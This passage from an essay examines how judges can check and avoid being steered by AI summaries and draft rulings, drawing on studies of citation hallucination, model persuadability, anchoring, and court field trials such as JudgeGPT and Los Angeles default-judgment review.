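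The summary gives both dates correctly and cites the right article for the deadline. Comparing the dates with the scans takes roughly two minutes, and reading the cited article and three judgments takes roughly ten, but these checks may well miss the error. To find it, the judge has to read the rule on how to calculate time limits, which may be in a different article or even a different act, and find the envelope. This takes about six minutes, four for the rule and two for the envelope, provided the judge thinks of looking for the error.

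Inventions are easier to find than omissions because the judge can look up what the tool has written. If it gives six citations, she can check each one and know when she has finished. But nobody has a list of everything a summary could have contained, so she has to find what is missing from the file or her own knowledge. A specialist would know the posting rule by heart, but a new judge, or one covering for a colleague, might not. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, makes the judge less likely to look for omissions.

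Research has a similar weakness. Many tests count citations that don't exist because these are easy to count. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes the more useful approach of treating invented content as unavoidable and concentrating on showing the reader unsupported claims and omissions.

Simple cases raise the same questions every time, so judges who handle housing allowances could write a fixed list once, including which day the period starts, whether posting or arrival counts, whether a holiday extends the deadline and whether the applicant gave a reason for the delay. The tool would have to answer each question with an article or page number, or state that it found nothing. A judge would notice an empty line next to "Does posting or arrival count?" much more easily than a sentence missing from a fluent paragraph. CEPEJ's board recommends a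 related method for drafting, in which the judge first enters the essential points in a template and the AI will not generate a draft until she has. At the end, someone checks that the draft matches those points.

### How often the citations are wrong

The best-known figures on hallucination in legal research tools are already old. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. They registered the study's design in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering or damaging results afterwards. The tools used retrieval but still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's tool and 43% for GPT-4, a general model.

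In that study, a hallucination is a false statement or a claim that the cited source does not support, even if no citation is fabricated. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) presents the 17–33% as the share of answers with fabricated citations, which shows that even specialists in legal citation can misdescribe a real source.

The tests took place in 2024, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated as evidence against current products. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that current products are reliable. beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool. One brief cannot establish an error rate, and no comparable independent test of the current versions seems to exist.

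More recent research has tested language models without any database, and the results depend heavily on what the models have to cite. *NitiBench+* (2026), published in November, tested 33 models on Thai statutes. The 13 proprietary models almost never cited a section that does not exist. Small open models did far worse: Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited, and Thai models of similar size invented between 2.0% and 23.8%. Extra legal training lowered GLM 5.3 Flash's rate only from 14.9% to 11.1%. Two open DeepSeek models did about as well as the proprietary ones, so openness is not the problem. But a court that wants to run a self-contained system on its own modest hardware may have to use one of the small models.

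Case law is much harder for models than statutes. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) asked 21 models to give exact citations of American judgments from memory, and the best scored below 7 out of 100. On tasks of this kind, 20 of the 21 had a "misleading answer rate" above 94%, because they usually named a specific authority that was wrong or hardly relevant. The contrast with the Thai results is plausible, because a statute book has a limited number of sections, which lawyers cite constantly, while most judgments are rarely cited. A model could therefore name the right article on the housing deadline and still invent the judgment on how to count it.

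Updating a court's tool to a newer model can make it more likely to invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

Counting invented citations does not catch a real judgment that the tool has misdescribed, which may be the error that matters most to a judge. *NitiBench+* checks in its count only whether the cited section exists, not whether it supports the answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) argues for checking each claim separately against the authority cited for it, because retrieval tools can add unsupported inferences to real sources. This is slower, but it is the only way to catch such misdescriptions.

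Some fabricated citations come from the parties rather than the court's tool. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tool's summary of the resident's claim may be accurate and still repeat a judgment that her chatbot invented. The note should therefore show which citations come from the parties and which from the database.

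### The Polish judges' exam

After building their system, Karp and colleagues entered three models in the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6, a smaller open model from Poland. The team did not see the questions in advance, worked within the candidates' time limits and submitted the models' output unedited. The official examining committee marked it.

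In a separate trial on 101 cases, the models did well on formal checks. They extracted dates, fees and similar details, and ordinary software then calculated the deadline. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no items and 98.1% on the others. It identified the filing date correctly in every case, but the date from which the deadline runs in only 97%. Working out which date the law counts from is harder than reading a date, and the housing case depends on that difference.

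Those percentages make the models look slightly better than they are. The models worked from prepared descriptions of the facts, whereas a court's tool has to find the facts in the case file. Also, only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that labelled every appeal timely would have been right 96% of the time.

In the exam's 50-question knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude answered 30 questions before running out of time and got 20 right. The committee had expected more than 90%. When the researchers later gave the models the same ten retrieved provisions for each question, GPT-4.1's score rose from 72% to 84%, but Claude's fell from 64% to 54%. Two tools can therefore differ greatly in reliability even when they use the same database and search.

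The written part required candidates to write a full judgment on one set of facts. To pass, they had to score at least 50 points out of 100 and make no fundamental errors.

| Model | Examining committee | GPT-4o as examiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik-11B-v2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three models zero points for their use of legal provisions. One text cited a nonexistent Article 514(4) of the procurement law. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant case law and addressed a legal problem that did not arise from the facts. Its ruling was also the most convincing at first sight, and one comment from the judges was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

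The study supports using AI for notes on deadlines and formal defects much more than for draft rulings. But its evidence on drafts is limited, because each model wrote only one text about one case. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the exam with the much stronger models of 2026, which might pass.

### Using a second model as the checker

The table's last column shows why courts should be cautious about automating the checking. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave each text 28 points for legal provisions where the committee gave none. It scored the worst text only five points below the best.

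Later models do better on a narrower task. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them in a set of 1,300 excerpts. GPT-5, allowed to search for sources, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, was only 55.0%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. If both figures cover the same results, precision was about 41%, so most of the alarms were false. In a court where fewer citations are wrong, an even larger share would probably be false. All five models had difficulty with the subtler kinds of error.

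A checker also depends on its database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* notes that the measured hallucination rate changes with the completeness of the collection used for checking. A program with an incomplete register will report real judgments as fabricated, and a judge who gets ten such warnings a day will soon ignore them.

Software is the right way to check whether a citation exists. A program can look up the number in a complete official register, without a language model. A person has to decide whether the judgment supports the sentence that cites it.

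### How far good advocacy sways a model

When a tool recommends an outcome, the judge also needs to know what influences the recommendation. A housing authority usually has lawyers, while a resident often writes her own claim. If the tool favours the better-written argument, it will tend to favour the authority.

Suttle and Lillis measured this effect in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, split equally between the two sides of each case. Twenty model configurations then acted as judges in a total of 24,000 trials, receiving the facts and one argument per side in each trial.

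Every advocate argued both sides equally often, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the argument. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model judged. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The order of the arguments also affected who won. In a follow-up test, the researchers swapped only the two parties' places in the prompt. The winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 14–17% with GPT-5.1 and in 58% with the smallest GPT-5 model on its lowest reasoning setting.

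In another experiment, a model decided a case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11–18% of trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, but in 55–66% when the prompt also contained its first answer, as it would in a conversation. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when its first answer was included. If a judge objects to a recommendation and the model then agrees with her, its agreement may not be evidence that she is right.

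These numbers may not apply directly to simple cases, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately tested only hard questions. They expect a competent decision-maker to answer an easy question correctly whatever the advocates write. Human judges did not decide the same cases, so the study cannot show that models are easier to sway than people. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one only 100 times. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the models did, so the models apparently respond to something in the text that trained readers do not value.

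The models in this study are newer than those in the Polish exam, although none is from the latest generation. Without waiting for a retest, a court can test its own tool on closed files that have a clear answer. It can run each file twice, reversing the order of the submissions the second time. It can also have a lawyer rewrite the resident's claim without adding facts. In a simple case, neither change should affect the recommendation.

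### What it means that a model follows precedent

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with human judges by giving it an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case, and varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also the case with law students, but the opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, without success.

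*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner is still not convinced that this makes the models good judges. He pointed out that law students apply the law just as rigidly, and suggested that people would not want them as judges.

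This objection is weaker than it sounds in simple administrative cases. A finding about the date of a postmark should not depend on how likeable the applicant is. If a fixed rule settles the case, the judge, like the tool, should follow it. The objection becomes strong when the judge must decide whether two weeks of illness, or a confusing letter from the authority, is a good reason for being late.

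The researchers in the war crimes experiment supplied the precedent, so the experiment does not test whether a tool can find the right one. In the housing case, a model that follows precedent perfectly but never receives the posting rule will be completely consistent in rejecting applications that were posted in time but arrived late. The choice-of-law result does not conflict with the instability that Suttle and Lillis found, because their cases had no agreed answer, while the choice-of-law case had rules to apply. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's consistency is useful only after a judge has confirmed that the case is simple and the rule complete.

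Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. The same problem arises when a judge asks a tool why its note left something out. To check a recommendation, the judge has to go back to the file and the law.

### A checking procedure

Before the file reaches the judge, software should check the official registers to confirm that every cited judgment exists and that the cited version of each law was in force on the relevant date. This check can run in every case at almost no cost, and the judge needs to see only the citations that fail it.

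The judge then makes five checks herself. The times are rough estimates for the 40-page housing file, with three cited judgments.

| Order | What the judge does in every case | Error she can find | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the dates and facts that decide the case with the scanned pages | Misread date | 2 |
| 2 | Reads the whole article behind the decisive rule, and the rules on calculating time limits | Missing exception, repealed version | 5 |
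| 3 | Reads the person's own explanation in full and looks through the documents that the note does not mention | Omitted fact, such as the envelope or the hospital stay | 10 |
| 4 | Reads the relevant passage and the outcome of each judgment she intends to rely on | Real judgment misdescribed | 9 |
| 5 | Searches once for judgments that favour the side about to lose | Missing contrary judgment | 4 |

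The five checks take half an hour in total, while reading the whole file takes about an hour. In England and Wales, the judge has to read the documents anyway, so the first and third checks become part of her reading. The other three take 18 minutes, and she would spend most of that time on the law even without a tool. If a court's schedule leaves ten minutes for the case, she cannot do the checks, and the court should not give her the note to save time.

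The second check comes early because it can change what she looks for in the file. Once she knows that posting counts, the envelope on page 12 becomes the most important document in the case.

Court staff can check the rest by sampling. This includes the tool's reading of typed pages, the list of documents, dates that do not affect the outcome and general references to statutes. They can also test whether the tool finds judgments that they know are in the database. To check for omissions, someone who has not seen the note should read the full file, list what matters and compare that list with the note.

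The decisive facts don't belong in this group because sampling can leave too many errors undetected. If a tool misreads a date in 3% of files, a random sample of 100 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one such error (1 − 0.97^100). A sample without errors is good evidence that the rate is below 3%. Over 10,000 cases, though, a rate just under 3% means almost 300 wrong dates. A court can accept that many errors in the date on a covering letter, but not in the date that decides whether someone gets help with the rent.

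Staff should choose the sample at random, not from cases with complaints, and take a new one whenever the supplier changes the model, the search settings or the database. If a sampled item proves unreliable, it moves to the judge's list until the supplier has fixed it and a new sample has confirmed the fix.

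## Reaching a decision without being steered by the tool

A judge can make all five checks, find no mistake and still decide differently than she would have without the tool. Suppose the resident applied late because she was in hospital, and the law lets a court excuse a delay for good reason. The tool could produce a draft that excuses the delay or one that doesn't, and either could have the dates and the law right. If the judge would sign either draft, the outcome depends on which one the tool gives her.

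### How advice settles a case

Anchoring is the pull of the first proposed answer on a later judgement, and it affects professional judges too. Thomson Reuters describes research from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities on 167 US federal magistrate judges, in which anchoring, framing and other biases affected decisions in ways that could produce errors. In a later study, irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists several more experiments with the same result. It also cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. There is some evidence that judges can correct for a bias if they know about it and want to.

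A judge with automation bias stops checking the file herself, whereas an anchored judge still makes her own assessment but ends up too close to the proposal. If the tool reports that the file contains no excuse for the delay, the judge with automation bias never turns to page 31, where the excuse is. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable.

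Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time stress did not make it more frequent, possibly because there were too few cases to detect a difference. However, participants under time stress moved closer to wrong AI output, so their errors may have become more serious.

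A judge can also follow bad advice without any bias at all. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own, and who counts effort as a cost. In simplified form, she accepts if

P(AI is right) > P(she is right) − cost of her effort.

A judge may follow the tool even when she knows she is more reliable. Suppose she would be right in 97% of cases and the tool in 95%, and that working out her own answer takes 40 minutes. Over 1,000 cases, she would spend about 667 hours to avoid 20 errors, or 33 hours for each. A judge with a full caseload may well decide to use those hours for other work, though the 20 people affected by the errors would disagree.

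A finished draft makes disagreeing harder, because the judge has to write new reasons to replace it. It also removes an occasion for thinking. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that lawyers did their most important thinking in front of the blank page. This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but most people who write for a living will recognise it. By trying to write the reasons herself, a judge may discover that she cannot explain why six days in hospital do not excuse a two-day delay.

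### What happened when real judges received advice

The best evidence from working judges weakens the case for alarm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk scores in court, with a sample of 1,891. Some judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The others decided without it. Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from the other judges' rates.

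Judges may have reached the same result anyway, so the 70% doesn't measure influence. Other studies also found that judges often override such tools, and in Virginia one tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

That conclusion probably does not extend to draft rulings. A risk score is one of many considerations, and a judge who ignores it does not have to write anything in its place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately left out research on tools that generate documents. Their review is also overwhelmingly about the United States and predictions of behaviour, whereas the housing case concerns something that has already happened.

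A judge who often overrides the tool does not necessarily have good judgement. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice gave Black defendants longer sentences. In a separate American study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm and some did worse. Those who did better paid attention to aggravating circumstances that the algorithm had no data on, while those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misbehaviour before trial.

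The largest trial of a text-producing tool comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, got the chatbot and six lectures on how to use it. The second, with 180, got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The third, with 182, got only the general course.

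Court districts with more trained JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. A district where about 20% of judges were trained users, the median share, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the trial, without labeling which came first. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs for the trained group and 42% for the control group.

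These results warrant caution. If a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them resolved roughly 30% more cases. That is a large effect for a tool to which trained judges sent about five prompts a week, or a little over 200 in 40 weeks. The court records also cover only one year after the first group's training. The low number of appeals doesn't show that the rulings were right, because people who lose small cases often give up, and it will take years for higher courts to uphold or reverse enough rulings to tell. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the GPT model's preferences about 71% of the time, close to their agreement with each other, but a language model may still favour prose that another language model helped to write.

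The chat logs are more informative about steering. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have decided already and wanted the text written or edited. In another fifth, judges asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply reasoning or write an order with little input of their own. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most use, but one prompt in five is a large exception, and these judges knew that researchers kept the logs. The lectures appear to have shifted use towards prompts in which the judge had already decided, so training can affect whether judges reach a decision before turning to the chatbot.

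### AI help with default judgments

The experiment closest to a simple administrative case is from Los Angeles and concerns default judgments, which are rulings for the claimant because the defendant never responded. The court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In debt collection cases there, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court usually has to do this without hearing from the defendant. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and the average file has 55 pages, so they have a little over four seconds per page.

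Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 such cases in which the court had granted judgment under human control. In 4%, a major defect, such as a debt that was too old to claim, should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the amount was too high, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment.

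The team then built an assistant around GPT-4.1 that checks seven requirements one by one. For each, it extracts quotations from the file, and ordinary software confirms that they appear in the original. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with a link to the page. The user gets small recommendations that she can check one at a time, never a proposed ruling.

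The 66 participants were law students, not judges or court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 6.0%, and each requirement took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest where participants had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors on the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off.

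Assisted students were also better at stopping bad claims. They reduced 94% of the inflated amounts, compared with 61% for students working alone, and rejected 82% of the cases with a fatal defect, compared with 73%. There were only 18 inflated amounts and 11 fatal defects, so the percentages could easily have been different.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. They found 63% of the defects in the debtor's address with the assistant and 68% without it, a difference of about one case. Assisted students scored 91% on whether the amount matched the original claim, while the assistant alone would have scored 93%.

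This is good evidence that a tool can help people who see its advice first, despite what one might expect from the research on anchoring. The design probably matters a lot. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, while giving users evidence they could check reduced it. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

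The students worked under easier conditions than those in a court. They had two and a half times as long per case as the Los Angeles staff, a checklist that the court does not normally use, and no backlog. Nobody used the assistant long enough to become complacent. The team plans a year-long study in the court, which should provide much more evidence about habits. The seven requirements also don't cover whether someone had a good excuse.

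### Whether it matters who goes first

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if lay people see an AI assessment before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with seven witness statements each and judged whether the defendant was guilty. A supposed AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others judged first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong AI support made people less accurate, particularly when it came before their own judgement.

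They modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see its assessment first, then press one button to validate it or another to modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% also covers decisions about prisoners classed as low-risk, but the software's accuracy does not easily explain such frequent agreement. The Ukrainian ministry's draft would give judges much the same choice, between signing and rejecting.

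Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In one, people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were the most accurate. In another, people had to identify the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate, and those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first. Neither order eliminated the bias.

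None of these people were judges. Agudo and colleagues defend this choice by citing work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. But in the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, law students and federal judges reacted in opposite ways to the same case, so it is risky to assume that judges would respond to a draft as students or lay people do. The anchoring studies on real judges make it plausible that the order matters in court too, but they do not show how much.

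### Four working orders

In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects to AI-generated rulings. He argues that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who gets it "before the judge has taken their own position". A local judge, who spoke anonymously and had not used the tool, made the same argument, calling the AI's tentative decision a "reference point" for everything that follows. The court responds that judges in its pilot must review and edit each draft. But they do so only after seeing the proposed result, so this requirement does not answer the objection.

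Hochman acknowledges that a law clerk's tentative ruling has the same effect. His objection is therefore more about the order of work than about AI, and a court can meet it by having the judge decide before any person or tool proposes an outcome.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas with over 20 years on the bench, already works roughly this way. According to Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, he uploads the filings before a hearing and has AI produce a timeline of the case, which would take his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows particularly well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided. Two state judges Wu interviewed, in Florida and California, also said they decide first and draft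 afterwards.

His practice keeps a ready-made draft from influencing the outcome, but the tool can still influence him earlier. A list of weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument can steer a judge who has not asked for the same list about the defendant's. He also has clerks, hearings and usually lawyers on both sides. In 2025, two other federal judges issued documents with invented citations and quotations, and attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers in those cases noticed the errors, but a resident without a lawyer probably would not.

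The time a court loses by choosing a safer order of steps depends on the case. The table uses invented estimates for the 40-page housing file, allowing one minute a page, and assumes the judge does each step properly.

| Working order | What the judge does (minutes) | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | Reads the file (40), works out the law (20), decides (5), writes the ruling (35) | 100 | |
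| Tool first | Opens the draft, makes the five checks (30), edits (5) | 35 | 65 |
| File first, then tool | Reads the file (40), opens the draft, checks its law (18), compares and edits (12) | 70 | 30 |
| Provisional decision first | Reads the file (40), works out the law (20), writes down the outcome and main reason (5), edits the tool's draft of that decision (10) | 75 | 25 |
| Tool as critic | Does everything herself (100), then reads the tool's objections (5) | 105 | None, 5 extra |

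The tool-first order saves 65 minutes a case, 28 of them because the judge skips the full reading of the file. Where judges must read the documents anyway, as in England and Wales, the same order takes about 63 minutes and saves 37. Deciding first then takes 12 minutes longer per case than the tool-first order, and only five minutes longer than reading the file and then opening the draft.

Reading the file before the draft, but without reaching a decision, is an unsatisfying compromise. Knowing the facts helps the judge notice that the draft omits the hospital stay. But if she is still undecided about whether illness excuses the delay, she sees the proposed answer when it can influence her most.

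A judge who makes a provisional decision risks becoming attached to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list confirmation bias among the failings that experiments have found in judges. In one experiment, lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own. They did so in 7% of cases. People who revise so rarely are well protected against bad advice, but they are also likely to ignore good advice. The participants knew the computer was right only 68% of the time, so their stubbornness was partly reasonable.

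A court can instead have the judge and the tool decide each case independently, with the judge looking again at the cases where they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people and AI are more accurate when their independent decisions are combined than when the AI advises the person. If a judge errs in 3% of cases and a tool in 5%, the cases have only two possible outcomes, and the errors are unrelated, the two would disagree in about 77 of 1,000 cases and both be wrong in one or two. In practice, more shared errors would go unnoticed, because a missing rule or a misleading file can mislead both. The method also saves no time on the other 923 cases unless the tool also drafts the rulings.

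The tool influences a judge's reasoning least when the judge uses it only as a critic. Birss's use of Copilot on finished drafts comes close to this. This approach can improve rulings, but it doesn't help a court with a backlog produce more of them.

Any rule that judges must decide before reading the tool's draft is easy to evade. The software can keep the draft closed until the judge enters a provisional outcome, but a judge in a hurry can type "dismiss" and then read the tool's proposal. Requiring one sentence of reasons with a page number makes this harder but not impossible.

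### How many of the tool's errors the judge must catch

Whether advice helps depends partly on the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that the judge notices and corrects. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a judge working alone would be wrong in 30. A court that adopted the tool's output without review would make 20 more errors than the judge would alone.

If the judge catches a share c of the tool's 50 errors and never rejects a correct output, 50 × (1 − c) errors remain. This is fewer than the 30 errors she would make without the tool only if c is above 40%. At exactly 40%, she corrects 20 of the tool's errors and signs the other 30.

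Judges also reject correct outputs. If she wrongly rejects 1% of the 950 correct ones, she adds 9.5 errors:

50 × (1 − c) + 9.5 < 30, so c > 59%.

If the judge rejects 2% of the correct recommendations, she has to catch more than 78% of the wrong ones. If she rejects more than about 3.2% of the correct ones, those rejections alone exceed 30, and even catching every wrong one is not enough.

The required rate also changes quickly with the quality of the tool.

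| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Catch rate needed, no wrong rejections | Catch rate needed, 1% wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 0% | Above 32% |
| 50 | Above 40% | Above 59% |
| 100 | Above 70% | Above 79% |

A judge could always match her unaided result by ignoring the tool. She does better with it only if it prevents more errors than it causes. If she would make 30 errors alone, and the tool prevents 15 of them but causes 10 new ones, she ends with 25. Worledge and colleagues counted both effects among their students and found that the gains were larger than the losses.

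The students caught "most" of the assistant's mistakes, meaning more than half, which exceeds the 40% threshold but not necessarily the 59% one. They were also beginners with ten minutes, a checklist and quotations they could click on, so the result should not be applied to a judge reviewing a four-page draft on a busy afternoon.

A tool can reduce the total number of errors and still leave some people worse off. An unaided judge's 30 errors may be scattered among applicants, while the tool's remaining errors may all affect people who posted their forms from hospital. Counting errors also gives each one equal weight, although wrongly granting an allowance costs the authority some money and wrongly refusing one may cause the resident to lose her home.

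### Twelve minutes a case

A judge who decides 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. At one minute a page, the resident's file takes 40 minutes to read, so the judge doesn't have time to read it all, let alone work out the law, decide the case and write the decision.

In 12 minutes she can read 12 of the 40 pages. Suppose the tool's draft omits one decisive document, which is equally likely to be on any page and which she would always recognise. She would then catch 30% of such errors, below even the easier threshold of 40%. An experienced judge chooses her pages better than chance would. But if she reads only the pages that the draft cites, she will catch almost none of these errors, because the draft does not cite the omitted document.

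By the same estimates, a judge who needs 100 minutes for a case like this finishes almost five in an eight-hour day. If she decides first and then lets the tool draft, she needs 75 minutes and finishes just over six, a third more. If she does the five checks but doesn't read the whole file, she could finish about 13. She could finish 40 only by signing most drafts more or less unread.

Real workloads vary widely. The Pakistani judges in Mehmood and colleagues' trial decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes a case, excluding hearings. Los Angeles allows four minutes for a check that took trained research assistants 14. The audit of the Los Angeles default judgments shows that removing the AI does not restore human control when time is that short. A well-designed assistant might even improve matters there, because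 the alternative is a hurried four-minute check rather than a careful reading.

### What a judge needs in order to control the tool

First, judges need enough time. A court should set the number of cases by how many minutes it takes to read, check and decide each one, and recalculate it only after measuring how much time the tool saves. If the court raises the daily quota as soon as the tool arrives, judges will have to make up the time themselves, most easily by reading less of the file. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions, but this would be hard to reconcile with judicial salaries. Crediting judges for the time a full reading takes has a similar effect.

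The judge also needs the complete file alongside the tool's output, including the original scans and any documents that arrived after the tool ran. A link from each statement to its source page is enough for her to check what the tool used, but she needs to be able to browse the rest of the file just as easily to find what it left out.

Keeping judges competent is harder than certifying their competence. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved juniors' drafting more than seniors'. On a later task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. The review also cites a study in which experienced doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI in which they found precancerous growths then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although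 the study's design cannot prove that AI caused the decline. New judges could decide simple cases unaided for their first year or so, and experienced judges could regularly decide a share of their cases without the tool. Both measures would reduce the court's savings from using it.

A judge is free to disagree with an AI output when rejecting it burdens her no more than accepting it. Approval targets, such as Russia's 80%, make rejection the harder choice, as does the Ukrainian ministry's plan to require reasons only when she rejects a draft. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI suggestions for students' writing, used a fairer rule. One group of 65 students had to justify every decision, including acceptances, on eight suggestions, four of which were deliberately flawed. *When AI performs, what remains?* notes that in other experiments, steps that add friction reduced over-reliance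 on AI, although users liked them less. Judges may also dislike having to justify every decision, but their complaints about the extra work would not prove that the rule is useless.

Finally, the judge should write the decisive reasons in her own words. The tool can supply the history of the case, the text of the statute and the standard closing paragraphs. In the housing case, she has to explain for herself why an illness from 10 to 15 March does or does not excuse missing the deadline on the 14th. This passage might be six sentences long and take ten minutes. If she can't write it without looking at the draft, she has not yet decided the case.

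## Telling the parties, keeping records and reviewing decisions on appeal

Suppose the judge writes those six sentences herself and dismisses the resident's claim. The resident can challenge the reasons on appeal. But the resident can't tell from them whether the judge had first read a note that cited only judgments against late applicants, because a ruling doesn't list everything the judge read.

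### What the person concerned needs to know

A resident can't contest a tool's influence unless she knows that the court used one. Knowing only that doesn't help her much, because a sentence like "the court may use AI" gives her nothing specific to answer. Knowing what kind of output the judge received helps more. She can then ask what a note left out, or whether the judge had decided the case before opening a draft ruling.

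The output itself is the most useful thing to disclose to the parties. If the court had sent the resident the summary that called her application two days late, she could have replied in one line that her sister posted it on 13 March and that the envelope is on page 12. She would notice that omission at once because she knows what happened, while a judge may never find it. But her reply only helps if she can send it before the ruling.

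### Whether the court should hand over the output

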